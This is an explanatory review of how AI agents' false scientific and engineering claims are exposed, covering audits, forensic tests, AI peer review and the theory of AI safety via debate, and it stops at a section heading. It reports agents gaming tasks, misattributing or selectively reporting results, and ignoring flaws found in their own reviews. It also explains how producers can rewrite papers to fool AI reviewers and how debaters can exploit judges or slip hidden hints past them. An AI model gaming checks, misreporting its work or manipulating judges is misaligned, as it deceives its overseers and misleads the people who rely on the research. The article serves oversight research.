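# Adversarial testing for AI-generated scientific and engineering falsehoods: methods, evidence and limits

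## Scientific falsehoods from AI and the checks designed to expose them

Adversarial testing of scientific and engineering claims means deliberately trying to expose false ones. A tester may look for conditions in which a reported result fails, or may give reviewers a known falsehood to see whether they notice it. The practice is older than AI, but it now also applies to experiments run and written up by AI agents, which are language models that plan work, run code and act on the results with little supervision. Here, a falsehood is any claim that is untrue or that its stated evidence does not support, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

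In a hypothetical case, a battery company gives an agent the charging records of 120 lithium-ion cells and asks for a model that predicts when a cell will wear out. The agent reports an average error of 2.1% on test data, against 6% for the company's existing method. An engineer reads the report and finds it plausible because the code runs, the plots look right, and published methods reach similar figures. A colleague then tries to disprove the claim by running the model on 20 cells from a new factory batch, which the agent never had, and the error is 11%. She reads the code and finds that the agent had randomly assigned the record of each charge to the training or test data, so nearly every cell had records in both. The model had learned to recognise individual cells, so it was less accurate on cells that were not in its training data.

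*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled evaluation in which an agent analysed the water balance of large river basins. The agent did not weight each grid cell by how much of it is land. This produced no error message, and the resulting figure was within a few per cent of the reference values and would have passed a visual inspection.

The agent in the battery case is the producer, the person or AI system that makes a claim and supplies the evidence. The colleague is a checker, who looks for falsehoods in what the producer supplies. If she argued her case to a manager who decides whether to adopt the model, she would be a critic and the manager would be the judge. A model can fill any of these roles, and sometimes fills several. In the agent runs that Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, each agent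 reviewed its own report as a last step. Agents often noted a serious flaw in this review but left the conclusion unchanged, since nothing in the set-up required them to act on the review.

### Five kinds of falsehood

The battery company's 2.1% figure came from a flawed experimental design, but it could also have been false for other reasons, and each needs a different check.

Fabrication means reporting data or results that were never produced, as when the agent trains no model and writes "2.1%" anyway. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, lists 30 conference submissions and preprints that come close to admitting it. They either leave blanks where results should be or describe their own numbers as, for instance, "simulated placeholder results" that somebody must replace before submission. Shah adds that such statements do not establish that AI was involved or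 that anyone meant to mislead. Authors and their tools also fabricate references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated references from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference.

A misattributed number is real but belongs to another experiment, metric or run. For example, the battery agent might have measured 2.1% on the training data and printed it in the column for test data. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers by hand and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were misattributed. Describing unsupported numbers as "made-up results" therefore often suggests the wrong remedy. Searching the agent's files for a misattributed number will not expose the error, because the number is there.

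Selective reporting misleads by omission, even when every number is true and attached to the right run. Suppose 20 runs of one method differ only by chance, with scores normally distributed and a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the 20 will on average beat the typical run by almost two points, so reporting only the best run makes luck look like improvement. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite InnovationEval, a 2026 case study in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the study's author removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

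A flawed design can produce a falsehood from genuine, complete and correctly labelled data. In one session that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited, an automated pipeline subtracted a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a model) from a climate model's output for the future and presented the difference as climate change. Both datasets were correct, but the subtraction was invalid. If the climate model runs *b* degrees too warm throughout, the difference equals the true warming plus *b*. The standard method subtracts the same model's simulation of the past, which cancels *b*.

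The remaining kind is a gamed measurement, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The producer scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Fei and colleagues describe an agent whose task was to learn from examples how to solve a set of differential equations. For one equation, the instructions happened to state the exact solution, sin(π*x*). The agent submitted that formula without ever opening the training data and achieved an error near zero. Its derivations were competent and its score was accurate, but the score did not measure what an agent can learn from data.

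### Honest error and deliberate deception

Most of these falsehoods can arise without any intent to deceive. Agents tend to report the work they meant to do rather than the work they did. Fei and colleagues found that the file that contradicts a claim is usually in the agent's own working directory, but the agent never compares the two. Even agents that game a task can do so openly. On a task that required a search for error-correcting codes for quantum computers, one agent submitted a program that printed a stored answer by default and ran the search only if a user turned it on. The agent explained this in a code comment.

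AI agents do not always skew results towards the more attractive conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, looked for hidden or misrepresented experiments in two case studies and found none. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 respondents had expected them to cherry-pick. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents misrepresent their results.

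Deliberate deception is harder to catch than honest error because the deceiver controls the traces that would expose it. A careless agent leaves contradictory log files and revealing code comments in place. A producer that wants a claim to pass, and knows what the checker will look at, can make the logs, code and tables agree. It can also run a copy of the check in private and revise its work until a version passes. A falsehood shaped in this way is an adaptive attack. The attacker need not change the science. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports that rewriting the abstract was enough to raise AI reviewers' ratings, even when the attacker did not know which model would review the paper. A check that works well on careless producers may therefore do much worse on a producer that has prepared for it.

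### The main adversarial checks

One way to test reviewers is to insert a known mistake into an existing paper and count how many of them find it. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, did this with published papers to test the AI reviewer they had built for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. They planted faults in the papers' story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and their system caught substantially more of them than a language model with a simple prompt. The tester knows the right answer, which is rare in science. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than authors' own mistakes, and the rest of the paper may still contradict them.

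Deceptive papers remove that contradiction. The tester builds the whole manuscript around a false result, so that the abstract, method and tables all support it, and then submits it to a human or AI reviewer. In the more demanding version, the tester also revises the paper after each rejection. This tests how a reviewer copes with a producer who wants to fool it.

A critic model looks for errors in a claim. In debate, two models argue against each other and a judge decides. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer unopposed. Simpler critics are already in wide use. The organisers of ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, offered authors a week's access to a Google tool that criticises drafts (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026, *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). At an earlier conference, 35.4%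 of responding authors with theoretical results said that the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This figure covers only authors who chose to respond, and it doesn't show how many of the tool's criticisms were mistaken. Only the authors receive the feedback, so they judge the criticisms of their own work and can use them either to correct the paper or to prepare a flawed one to get past reviewers.

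Provenance is the recorded path from a reported result back to the run, data and code that produced it, and a provenance audit follows that path for each claim. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had volunteer experts do this for 140 papers produced by a fully automated research system. The reviewers had the code, logs and raw output, and looked for eight kinds of failure, including fabricated results, methods missing from the code, and contradictory numbers. Such an audit depends on what the producer keeps and shares. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that a checker needs to reproduce a run. Even a successful trace establishes only that the number came from the stated experiment, which may still be badly designed.

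In the battery case, the engineer's colleague used a held-out test, which checks a result under conditions that the producer could not see or tune for. Such a test needs no access to the producer's files and can expose a falsehood even when nobody has guessed its cause. It is reliable only if neither the test conditions nor the answers have leaked to the producer. The agent that submitted sin(π*x*) passed a test on held-out inputs because it had got the answer from its instructions.

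Forensic tests check for numbers that could not have arisen in the way the author describes. If 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their mean must be a whole number divided by 28, so it can be 3.46 (97/28) or 3.50 (98/28) but not 3.49. In 2017, Brown and Heathers introduced the GRIM test, which applies this check. Another tool, statcheck, recomputes p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. When run on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology, it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. These methods need only the published text. They can show that numbers are inconsistent, often because of a typing or rounding error, but they will not catch a fabricator who simulates a complete dataset and analyses it correctly.

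### Testing a claim and testing a checker

Planted errors and deceptive papers test how well a checker works. Provenance audits, held-out tests and forensic tests ordinarily test claims, as does a critic. People often confuse these two kinds of test. Biswas and colleagues showed that their AI reviewer caught planted faults, but this result is not evidence that any paper submitted to AAAI-26 was true or false. It is just as easy to mistake a test of claims for a test of the checker. The experts in Tang and colleagues' audit flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers, and the study describes the gravest failures as "reliably caught". But nobody had planted a known set of falsehoods among those papers, so the audit cannot show how many the experts missed.

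Opinion surveys do not fill that gap. Authors and committee members at AAAI-26 rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews, on a five-point scale, for identifying technical errors. But they could only judge the reviews on errors that someone had pointed out or that they already knew about. Comparing two checkers has a similar limit. An automated reviewer gave the FARS papers a mean rating of 5.00 out of 10, while human experts gave them 3.23. The automated reviewer was more lenient, but the comparison does not show which rating was more accurate.

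Three fractions describe how well a checker performs. Suppose it examines 100 claims, of which 20 are false and 80 are sound. It flags 24 claims, of which 16 are false and eight are sound.

| Measure | In words | Fraction | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of falsehoods that the checker flags | flagged falsehoods / all falsehoods | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of sound claims that it wrongly flags | flagged sound claims / all sound claims | 8/80 = 10% |
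| Precision | Share of its flags that are right | flagged falsehoods / all flags | 16/24 = 67% |

A checker that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so recall means little without one of the other two measures. Precision falls when falsehoods are rarer, even if the checker stays the same.

Fei and colleagues measured two AI checkers against human experts on 50 agent runs. The first read only the transcript and spotted failures with 63.5% recall and 70.2% precision. The second could open the code, logs and data files and run programs, and it reached 80.7% recall and 85.4% precision. Access to the files probably accounts for much of the gain, though the second checker also followed more detailed instructions.

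In published results, "precision" sometimes measures how often a checker's approvals are right rather than how often its flags are. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that certifies a number when it can trace the number to the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certificates, a precision of 92%. But they could also trace 57% of the claims it declined to certify in one sample and 72% in another, so treating "not verified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right.

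### Why the matter is pressing in late 2026

Research is being produced faster than people can check it. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which names AI tools as one of the causes. The server capped submissions per author from October 1, but that month's total still rose to a record 42,152 (*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, Times Higher Education, 2026). FARS, the system that Tang and colleagues studied, wrote 166 papers in 417 hours at about $1,120 each. Fluent prose used to be a rough sign of care, but it is becoming less reliable. The journal editor Anna Wexler told Marketplace that AI gives articles a "sheen" while the underlying argument "isn't quite there" (*Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions*,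 2026).

AI now reviews papers too. The AAAI-26 system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each, alongside human reviewers. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct, though they list vulnerability to manipulation as a known concern. Bans have had limited effect. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports that some reviewers at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, were forbidden to use language models, but 22.5% of those who answered an anonymous survey admitted using one anyway. A paper written to get past an AI reviewer may therefore be reviewed by one even at a venue that forbids them.

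## Theory: when a rival model can expose a falsehood and when it cannot

A producer who knows which AI reviewer will read a paper can keep revising until that reviewer approves. One proposed safeguard is a second model, as capable as the producer, that wins only by persuading a judge that the paper's claim is false. The judge can be a person or a weaker model that could not have found the fault alone. Theorists have found conditions under which such a rival can expose any false claim, and others under which it fails even though it has identified the claim as false.

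### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a zero-sum game between two models. Both models see the same question, and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Theorists usually call the model that defends a claim Alice and its opponent Bob. Suppose Alice is the battery company's agent and defends her 2.1% error before a manager. Bob objects that records from the same cell appear in both the training and the test data. Alice replies that she assigned the records at random. Bob answers that random assignment is the fault, because each cell has hundreds of records, and he names the line of code that assigns them. The manager can read that line, even though she has not read the rest of the code and would not have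 known what to look for.

The complete case for or against a claim is a tree of every possible objection and reply. A debate follows a single path through it. If both sides choose their best moves, the judge can tell who was right from the end of that path, without seeing the rest of the tree. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves, but can watch two professionals play and see who wins.

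The proposal rests on the hypothesis that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. If the hypothesis holds, models trained against each other should learn to win by being honest. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, made it measurable by scoring each debate design on the accuracy of its most persuasive answer.

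### What perfect players could settle

To find the game's upper limit, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an arbitrary fast algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer only fairly easy questions on its own. If one model supplies a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a large sudoku. With an opposing model as well, it can settle claims of the form "there is a move that beats every reply".

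A small logical formula shows how. Let *x*, *y* and *z* each be 0 or 1, and suppose Alice claims that this is true:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z* : (*x* = 1 or *y* = 1) and (*y* ≠ *z*)

In words, there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* that makes both conditions hold. Alice picks the values for "there is" (∃) and Bob picks those for "for every" (∀), in the order in which they appear. Suppose Alice sets *x* = 1, Bob sets *y* = 0, and Alice sets *z* = 1. The judge puts the three values into the last part of the formula, finds that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner. If Bob had chosen *y* = 1, Alice would have answered *z* = 0 and still won. Opening with *x* = 0 would have let Bob win by replying *y* = 0, which breaks the first condition.

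If the order is instead ∃*x* ∃*z* ∀*y*, Alice must commit to *z* before Bob moves, so he sets *y* equal to *z* and breaks the second condition. The new claim is false and Bob wins, although the judge's task is the same. In both games, the judge checks only one of the eight combinations of values. With 100 variables there would be more than 10³⁰ combinations, and the judge would still check only one.

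Complexity theorists already knew that any problem in a class called PSPACE can be rewritten as a formula of this kind. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. So every such problem has a fast judge for whom perfect play yields the right answer. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy, since nobody expects real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

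One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. Bob makes her divide her count between the two halves of the range, picks a half in which she is lying, and repeats the process on that half.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count for each half | True counts | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 12–15 |
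| 12–15 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, and then that 15 is 3 × 5 and so not prime. Doubling the range adds only one round. But Bob could choose the right half each time only because he knew the true counts, which no real model would know for an astronomically large range. The theorem avoids this difficulty because it assumes both players have unlimited computing power.

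### Faults that neither side can find

Real models have limits, and a dishonest debater can exploit them. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trials in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. They had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but the dishonest side could still often build what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody, including its author, could locate.

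A debater can defend a wrong answer without knowing where the argument fails. The debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about even odds of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater would argue. The debater asserts it, argues that the answer follows, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater has many relevant premises, some of them false, from which a false conclusion follows easily. Since the debater never learned which premises are false, no amount of questioning will reveal them.

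Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two large primes. An honest debater can prove that it has factors by running a standard test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it, so it has none. One of these statements must be false, but an opponent who could always tell which one could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, and no known method efficiently factors numbers of that size. The honest debater can only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

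Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would fool a judge for long, because the judge could learn that factoring is hard and that failing to find factors therefore proves little. They were more worried about the physics arguments. For every physics question they were studying, including ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, they could construct an obfuscated argument that they could not tell from an honest one. The only apparent way to find the flaw was to examine every step. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) still cites these trials as a reason to test debate rules on people.

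Honest arguments can be as long and fragile as obfuscated ones. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments for comparison, and each had reached around 30 steps with less than half of the tree filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final points, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably an unreasonable requirement. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says that a flaw is unlikely, and another who says that there is probably one somewhere. Almost every step that the judge checks in an obfuscated argument is sound, compared with every step in an honest one.

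If a 1,000-step argument has one fatal flaw, a judge who checks 20 steps at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the judge initially thought the argument was 50% likely to be sound, finding no flaw in those 20 steps raises that probability only to 50.5%. The judge would have to check 500 steps to have an even chance of finding the flaw.

Random checks work better if the conclusion can survive a few mistakes. Suppose it is false only if at least 50 of the 1,000 steps are wrong. Then, if it is false, 20 random checks will find a mistake nearly two times in three. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or would take many flaws to fail. In complexity theory terms, debate between limited players can establish only claims that have a proof short enough for a fast checker to verify directly, a far smaller class than PSPACE.

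### Making the producer commit to every step

One of Barnes and Christiano's earlier fixes, cross-examination, is meant to stop a dishonest debater from saying something ambiguous and later adopting whichever meaning suits. It saves a copy of the model whenever the model makes a statement and lets the opponent question that copy later. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. If Alice says that she tested on "separate data", Bob can ask her saved copy whether that means separate cells or separate charges. The copy must then either contradict the code or concede Bob's point.

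If the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to claims whose proofs are exponentially long, provided that each step is easy to check. Cross-examination forces a debater to reveal what its earlier statements meant, so it works on lies when the debater can identify the flaw in its own argument. It doesn't expose an obfuscated argument, because the saved copy of the debater being questioned can't locate the flaw either.

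Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a stricter protocol, doubly-efficient debate, in 2023. Alice must write out her entire argument in steps small enough for the judge to check. Bob reads it and may stop at any step he believes is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. If one step in 1,000 is flawed, Bob reads all 1,000 and the judge reads one. The RSA-2048 trick fails here because Alice cannot write out the search for factors that she claims to have completed.

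Human judgements vary, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates it. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the answer is yes. Alice and Bob then jointly generate a random number that determines the answer, so neither can rig it. If Bob disputes a probability, the judge estimates it from repeated samples and compares the estimate with Alice's figure. The guarantee requires that a small shift in the probabilities of individual answers change the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times as much. The number of samples depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument. However, the constants in the formula are better suited to a proof than to practical use, since even with *K* = 1, settling one dispute takes at least about 20 million sampled answers.

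In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In their construction, Alice writes down the output of every gate in a logic circuit that computes the answer, and Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit of *m* gates this takes log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates. The researchers prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. They put the figure for a million-bit input at around 20, but it could be somewhat higher because the bound depends on the size of the circuit that checks the debate. If that circuit had a trillion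 gates, the formula would give 43.

These numbers are tiny, but they cover only what the judge reads. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which gate is wrong. The paper leaves open whether so little reading would still be enough if the debaters' computing power were limited, and what happens when the judge is a language model whose workings the debaters can't inspect.

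Limited debaters can use the doubly-efficient protocol, but their arguments have to be longer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) observe in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that a software producer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. This loses the main advantage of the original game, which is that the debaters expand only the part of the argument they disagree about.

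### Estimating instead of locating

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues first published in 2025, restores that advantage by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the judge settles the last one directly. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

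Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one of the ten is false, so the claim fails. Alice now has to show where he went wrong. She will most likely pick a true subclaim, for which his estimate was off by only 0.1. If she uses the same trick on that subclaim, his error in the next round is at most 0.01. She gains very little because her trick relied on Bob having to know something that neither of them knew. The authors prove that for any strategy Alice adopts, Bob has a set of probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. Computing them takes him little more effort than she spends.

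The rules must also protect an honest Alice from a dishonest Bob. If he rates her true claim as false, she follows his error down the tree. Eventually he must either contradict his earlier estimate or reach the point where the judge decides, and she gains points in either case. Rewards grow each round so that this gain outweighs her earlier losses.

That protection fails if Bob can spread his error across many subclaims. Suppose Alice's claim is true and rests on ten necessary subclaims, all true. A dishonest Bob can say that one of the ten must be false, that he cannot tell which, and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is off by only 0.1. An honest Bob would give the same estimates for an obfuscated argument, so the scores cannot distinguish the two cases.

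The theorem therefore protects Alice only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if its conclusion has at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong. A smaller *ρ* means a sturdier argument. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all studies) to be wrong. An error rate of 1/4 among the favourable studies can thus overturn the conclusion with certainty, so *ρ* is 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, an error rate of 1/1,000 is enough, so *ρ* is 1,000.

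The protocol catches falsehoods but also rejects some sound claims. A dishonest Alice loses on average whether or not her argument is stable, because Bob's guarantee does not depend on stability. But an honest Alice will also lose if she can defend a true claim only with an unstable argument. The proven bound on Bob's effort grows in proportion to *q*·2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of subclaims per split. That factor is 128 for two subclaims and over ten billion for ten, so a literature of 99 drug studies could not enter the debate as a single split.

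The 2025 version of the proof mistakenly defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the corrected theorem of July 2026 uses the separate probability of each subclaim instead.

Three months later, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the estimates with a simpler method. After Alice splits her claim and says which subclaims are true, Bob has two options. He can show that her argument is too fragile, in which case she loses at once, or he can pick a subclaim at random, with probabilities that he calculates from the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the studies favour the drug. If it is false that a majority do, at least a quarter of the studies she cites must be bad, so a random pick finds a bad one at least a quarter of the time. If she claims only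 50 favourable studies out of 99, one bad study would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he objects to the fragility instead.

With *d* levels of splitting, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/*ρᵈ* per debate. With three levels and *ρ* = 4, that probability is at least 1/64, so about 190 debates will catch a false claim 95% of the time. An exhaustive search with 99 subclaims at each level would cover nearly a million final points. The 1/*ρᵈ* guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average across questions. Honesty is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier.

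Li and colleagues also prove that, under the usual assumptions, no protocol can do fundamentally better than random checking on a fragile argument. If Bob and the judge together consult human judgement *m* times, and have no other way to learn about the final points, their advantage in telling a true claim from a false one is at most *m*/*ρᵈ*. For the chain of 1,000 steps, 20 checks give at most 20/1,000, the same 2% as before. This is consistent with the 20-odd bits of debate query complexity, which assumes that Bob already knows where the flaw is. A real critic falls somewhere in between, because it has expert knowledge that may lead it to a weak step, and the theorem does not cover such knowledge.

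Robustness to wrong answers seems to matter more than having a rival model. Li and colleagues describe work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) in which a single prover with no opponent can convince a fast checker, as long as the computation tolerates a small share of wrong answers.

A scientific argument based on many independent studies is often robust to error, while one based on a single experiment is usually fragile. The battery agent's 2.1% fails if the data split, the metric or the column label is wrong. A producer can make a claim more robust by repeating the work. Suppose the claim is that most of nine laboratories would confirm a result, and six report that they did. If the claim is false, at least two of those six must be wrong, so checking one of the six at random has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a bad one. For parts of an argument that cannot tolerate any error, such as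 mathematical derivations, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters supply proofs that a computer can verify and keep debate for the rest.

### When the judge is wrong

All these guarantees assume that the judge decides the last point correctly, or at least that errors are rare. Irving sets out this assumption in a 2025 post, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The theory starts with a procedure that would reach a safe answer by consulting people many times. Running it in full would be impractical, so debate skips most of the steps. If the full procedure would go wrong because people misjudge some of the steps, debate has the same fault.

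Taking the majority of repeated judgements reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 judgements is right about 98% of the time. But suppose the manager in the battery case believes that random assignment always makes a test fair. Whenever a debate ends on whether Alice's random split was fair, the manager will rule for Alice, however often she is asked. A judge who is wrong on only 1% of questions may look reliable, but a debater who knows which 1% can steer the argument to those questions. Bob can also defeat a true claim by attacking a sound step that the judge wrongly disbelieves.

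Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call this judge hacking. They argue that systematic errors in judging could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk, according to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The premise that judges make systematic errors is realistic. When Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, added rhetorical tricks to one side of a debate, human verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong.

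A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues predict that if the members share a bias, a majority vote will preserve it however many there are. Many language models learn from similar data, which makes them poor candidates in this respect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how far the errors of model judges overlap and finds that nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Under a standard formula, an average correlation of 0.44 between judges is enough to reduce nine votes to two. Established methods of combining the votes did not recover the loss.

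Debaters can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. Holland and colleagues show that a debater usually has many ways to win honestly and can choose among them for other purposes, such as hinting at something outside the debate's question. In the version with probabilities, Alice can shift each report by less than the judge's tolerance, so no single report loses her the debate, but the amount she conveys this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Selective reporting in science misleads in a similar way. Holland and colleagues propose an extra check for deviations that persist over several rounds, but it only limits the tactic and does not eliminate it.

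### Claims that rest on data

In the prime-counting game, the judge can test 15 herself, and nothing Alice says can change the result. Empirical claims can rarely be checked this way. An argument about the battery model may come down to whether cell 47 held 1.04 ampere-hours after its 300th charge. The manager was not in the laboratory, and the cell may no longer exist. She has only a number in a file, which the producer may have supplied, and two models cannot usefully debate that number if nobody can show her the evidence behind it. Irving and colleagues recognised this limit from the start. They wrote that agents may reveal a large body of evidence piece by piece, but that this works only if what they reveal cannot be a lie.

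How much of the theory applies therefore depends on the kind of falsehood. Debate is best suited to flawed designs, where both sides accept the data but disagree about what follows from them. In the climate case, a critic needs only to point out the invalid subtraction, and a judge can follow why it is invalid. Debate can also expose misattributed numbers and gamed tests if the judge can open the logs, code and instructions. Selective reporting is harder to expose because the evidence is in runs that the producer left out, which a critic who has only the paper cannot see. A critic can expose contradictions in fabricated data, but will find none if the fabricator was careful.

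Computer simulations are a partial exception, since a judge can repeat a step instead of trusting a record of it. Irving and colleagues describe a debate in which one debater states the result after *n* steps and after *n*/2, the other says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues note that this works only for deterministic simulations. A simulation that uses random numbers becomes deterministic if the producer discloses the random seed, but most of the automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined do not disclose it.

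Much scientific knowledge also does not take the form of an argument. Barnes and Christiano observe that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write out, in reasonable time, a case that a layperson could verify step by step. A chemist may distrust a spectrum because she has seen thousands of others. In a debate she would have to turn that experience into premises, and she might lose to an opponent whose false premises are easier to state. A similar problem arose on a small scale in the physics debates, where one honest argument had a weak point because its author had not considered which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support it.

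Debate can still narrow an empirical dispute to one observation that somebody could make. If Alice and Bob disagree only about how the model performs on cells from a new batch, the manager can order a test on those cells and ignore the rest of the argument. The evidence then comes from a measurement that neither debater controls. When no new measurement is possible, the verdict depends on whether the existing files are genuine, and checking that requires an audit of where they came from.

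## Theory: what a passed test is worth

Any audit, critic or held-out test lets some false claims through, and readers rarely know which ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability using new evidence, gives the probability that a passed claim is false. The calculation requires the checker's recall, its false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all checked claims that are false.

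### The value of one pass

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 papers and 50 of them make a false central claim. Its checker has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False papers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound papers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All papers | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, so a flagged paper is still more likely to be sound than false. Of the 865 papers that pass, 10 are false. A pass has therefore lowered the chance of falsehood from 5% to about 1.2%. In terms of odds, the rule is:

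odds of falsehood after a pass = odds before × (1 − recall) / (1 − false-positive rate)

Here the odds that a paper is false start at 50 to 950. Multiplying them by 0.2/0.9, the rate at which false papers pass divided by the rate at which sound ones do, gives odds of 10 to 855 for a paper that passes.

Now suppose whoever wrote the 50 false papers learns what the checker looks for and rewrites them until recall falls to 20%. Forty of them pass, along with the same 855 sound papers, so a pass lowers the chance that a paper is false only from 5% to about 4.5%. If recall fell to 10%, false and sound papers would pass equally often, and a pass would give no information about whether a paper is false. Below 10%, a pass would make a paper slightly more likely to be false, because false papers would pass more often than sound ones.

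Even a few prepared authors can do damage. If only ten of the 50 adapt, eight of their papers pass, along with eight of the other 40. The checker's average recall is still a respectable 68%, but those ten authors wrote half of the false papers that pass.

### Hidden retries

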